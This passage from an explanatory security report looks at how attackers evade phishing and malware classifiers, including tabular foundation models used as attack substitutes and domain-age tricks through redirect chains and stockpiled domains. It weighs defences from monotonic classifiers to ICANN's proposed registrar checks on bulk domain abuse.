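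This training requires the defender to know what each item is worth. When the simulated fraudster could also change the payment amount, the trained models still did better than undefended ones, but training for stronger protection didn't reliably provide it. Phishing pages have no stated value. A defender could assign a higher gain to pages that imitate banks than to those that imitate forums, but would have to justify that estimate too. The training also needs gradients, so it doesn't work on tree ensembles.

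### Newer models for tables

More recent work covers tabular foundation models, which are neural networks trained in advance on many artificial tables. They classify a new item by comparing it with labelled examples supplied at the same time, called the context, and need no further training. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) tests two of these models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, on data about phishing addresses, loans and hospital patients.

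On the loan data, the two foundation models classified 8.5% and 10.2% of the attacked items correctly, compared with 52.6% for the best specialised model. Djilani and colleagues then replaced examples in the context with attacked versions, which raised one foundation model's accuracy from 9.9% to 41.2% without changing the model. Ordinary adversarial training was still much more effective, and the best specialised model reached 81.5% with it.

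The attacker in Djilani and colleagues' study has a distance budget, not a financial one, so the results don't show what an evasion would cost. But they do bear on the cost of finding an evasion, which feature schedules leave out. An attacker who can't see a detector can practise on a substitute. The study found that a foundation model is an easy substitute to set up, and that attacks designed on it also worked against random forests and XGBoost. An attacker with a modest set of labelled pages could therefore skip much of the work of building a copy, so keeping a detector secret protects it less than before.

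### Making cheap changes useless

A monotonic classifier is one whose suspicion score can't fall when certain features rise. If x′ is at least as large as x in those features and equal to it in all others, then

suspicion(x′) ≥ suspicion(x).

Chen and colleagues cite a malware detector of this kind by Incer and colleagues (2018). The design relies on the assumption that attackers can easily increase some features, for example by adding harmless code, but would find it very expensive to decrease them. If this holds, no amount of added code gets the program past the detector.

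The same idea could protect a phishing detector against added content, such as the hidden block that almost completely defeated one random forest. But the features have to be counts rather than shares. A page with ten links, all to other sites, can add 90 internal links and lower the share of outside links from 100% to 10%, but the number of outside links stays at ten. Large legitimate pages also have many outside links, though, and the detector can no longer use the rest of their content as evidence that they are legitimate.

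Chen and colleagues object that increasing a feature can take an attacker money or effort. A defender can still let a feature lower suspicion only in the direction that is hard for attackers to move it. For domain age, the detector can treat a domain as safer for being older, but not for being younger. If attackers can easily move a feature in both directions, neither should lower suspicion, which amounts to dropping the feature.

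### Hardening the features

Dropping easily edited features lowers accuracy, so it is often better to make them harder to fake. For example, a detector could give credit only for certificates whose issuer has checked a company's identity. Attackers could then no longer get a good value with a free certificate, but small honest sites that use free certificates would lose the credit too.

Following redirects stops a phisher from hiding a new domain behind an old link-shortening service. But if a detector checks the age of only the last domain in the chain, a phisher can evade it by sending visitors through new domains to an older one. Infosecurity Magazine describes ten domains that appeared on 2 July 2026 and led visitors through a tracking service to a fake AliExpress site. A security service had already tagged the fake site as phishing on 22 May, so its domain was at least 41 days old. A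 detector that blocks domains for their first 32 days would have stopped the ten new ones, but would have let visitors reach the fake site if it checked only the final domain's age.

The detector could use the age of the youngest domain in the chain instead. A phisher would then need every domain to be old, including the disposable ones that visitors click first. But a legitimate newsletter with a newly registered tracking domain would look as suspicious as a new site.

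The detector also needs access to the real chain. *Moving Beyond Associated Domain Checks* (Alvarez and Hughes) describes sites that show scanners a harmless page and send ordinary visitors to a malicious one. A detector inside the visitor's browser avoids most of this problem because it receives the same page as the visitor.

### Counting age from the last change of holder

A buyer can get an old domain within days because a sale before deletion usually leaves the creation date unchanged. A detector could counter this by measuring the time since the domain last changed owners. The buyer would then have to wait after the purchase, like someone who registers a new domain.

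Suppose the detector requires 180 days to pass after a domain changes hands, and the attacker pays $200 for a domain. If the attacker could otherwise earn 20% a year on that money, the wait costs about $20 per domain. The delay matters more, because an attacker who has only two weeks can no longer buy a domain and use it in time. But the rule doesn't affect an attacker with a stock of self-registered domains, because those never changed hands. Attackers can also still use hacked sites and hosting platforms.

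Attackers can also get around the measure by leasing a domain. Alvarez and Hughes report that criminals use parked domains, which have no real website, for attacks that may last only an hour or two. The domain's holder doesn't change, so the lease doesn't reset its age by either measure. They argue for a ban on such short leases but don't estimate what the leases cost.

Public records rarely show clearly when a domain changed owners, and privacy services can hide the owner's name. A defender could check whether the registrar, name servers and hosting all changed at once, but an honest owner who moves to a new provider would produce the same signs. A company that buys an established domain would also have its site treated as new. The measure needs testing on real pages before anyone relies on it.

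Any rule based on domain age also affects many honest newcomers. Aaron reports in *Cybercriminals are Driving Significant Domain Name Market Demand* that 85 million new domains were registered under generic endings in 2025. Of these, 8.5 million have since appeared on blocklists, and Interisle estimates that criminals registered about 20% of the total. A rule that blocks every new domain would therefore block about four honest ones for each malicious one.

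The ratio would be worse for phishing alone because the count also includes spam, suspected scams and listings with no stated type of abuse, according to CircleID's *What the Interisle Report Reveals, and What It Doesn’t, About DNS Abuse*. A defender can reduce the harm by using age only alongside other evidence, such as a password form on a page that imitates a brand, so that a new bakery's website would still load normally.

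### Raising real costs through registration rules

Registrars and the bodies that regulate them can change what domains cost, while a detector can only make attackers spend more at existing prices. ICANN's *Issue Report on DNS Abuse Mitigation* (2025) cites research showing that malicious buyers are highly sensitive to price, but notes that ICANN's policies can't cover pricing. Aaron adds that volume discounts and rebates encourage bulk sales, which benefit criminals who need many domains.

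A higher price would be effective against stockpiles. Raising the fee from $2 to $10 would make a stock of domains five times as expensive. But if criminals buy a fifth of new domains, honest buyers would pay about four-fifths of the increase.

ICANN is instead considering two rules that would make bulk abuse harder without setting prices. One would limit new customers' access to APIs, which let programs register many domains automatically. The limits could depend on the account's age and any abuse reports against it. ICANN expects that this would avoid the need to define how many domains count as "bulk". In comments summarised by ICANN (2025), Meta objected that the rule should explicitly address bulk registration for abuse, which it considers the real problem.

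Limits on new accounts would hinder a phisher who needs hundreds of domains immediately. A phisher who stockpiles domains and waits six months for them to age could let accounts age too, so account age would become another feature to prepare in advance. Honest web agencies and resellers would face the same delay when they open an account. The group that would draft this rule had not yet formed in June 2026, according to a briefing for ICANN's Governmental Advisory Committee.

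The other rule is further along. At present, a registrar that finds one malicious domain has no contractual duty to check the customer's other domains. The *DNSAM PDP 1 Initial Report* (2026) from GNSO, the ICANN body that makes policy for generic domains, proposes requiring this check. Registrars would look for domains connected by account, name pattern, shared servers or similar evidence. They would not have to check when the reported domain is a hacked site, or search other registrars' customers.

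In an ICANN study published in October 2026 (OSIR, *ICANN*), researchers took malicious domains newly registered in one week of September 2025 and searched public data for others registered alongside them. They found at least one for 56.4% of the domains. Their strongest single method, which found matches for 32.6%, looked for domains with the same registrar and name servers created within hours of each other.

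The effect on a stockpiler would depend on how they divide the domains among accounts. Someone who keeps all 1,800 in one account could lose the whole stock after the first report. A more careful stockpiler, who puts each day's ten registrations in a separate account and later uses all ten on the same day, would lose only domains that were already in use. This takes 180 accounts, which adds $0.50 per domain if each account costs $5 to open. The rule would cost the careful stockpiler much more if registrars could link the accounts by other evidence, but the stockpiler can respond by spreading them across registrars.

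It is also unclear what registrars would do with domains that attackers have stockpiled but not yet used. The proposal would require registrars to find out whether connected domains "are used for DNS Abuse", which may not cover unused domains. Elsewhere, GNSO describes the check as a way to identify domains registered for the purpose of abuse, which would include the stockpiled ones. The final wording could therefore determine whether the rule makes it more expensive to age domains or only shortens campaigns already under way.

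The main side effect is false connections between domains with different owners. OSIR says the study's signals look a lot like ordinary automation. OSIR is a registrar that sells automated registration, so it has a commercial interest in saying this, but the concern is reasonable. A web agency that uses one script to register ten clients' names will register them seconds apart, with the same registrar and name servers. GNSO warns registrars not to assume that domains with some shared attributes have the same owner.

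A mistaken suspension does more harm than a mistaken block by a detector. CircleID notes that an email filter can quickly reverse a block, while suspending a domain takes down every website and mailbox that depends on it. CircleID's *ICANN Commenters Urge Limits on Proposed Domain Abuse Checks* reports that commenters on the proposal broadly supported the checks but asked for stronger evidence requirements. CADE's *ICANN opens public comment on DNS abuse mitigation proposals* reports that the working group plans to begin reviewing the comments at ICANN's meeting in Bali. An analyst should leave a rule out of the cost schedule until it takes effect.
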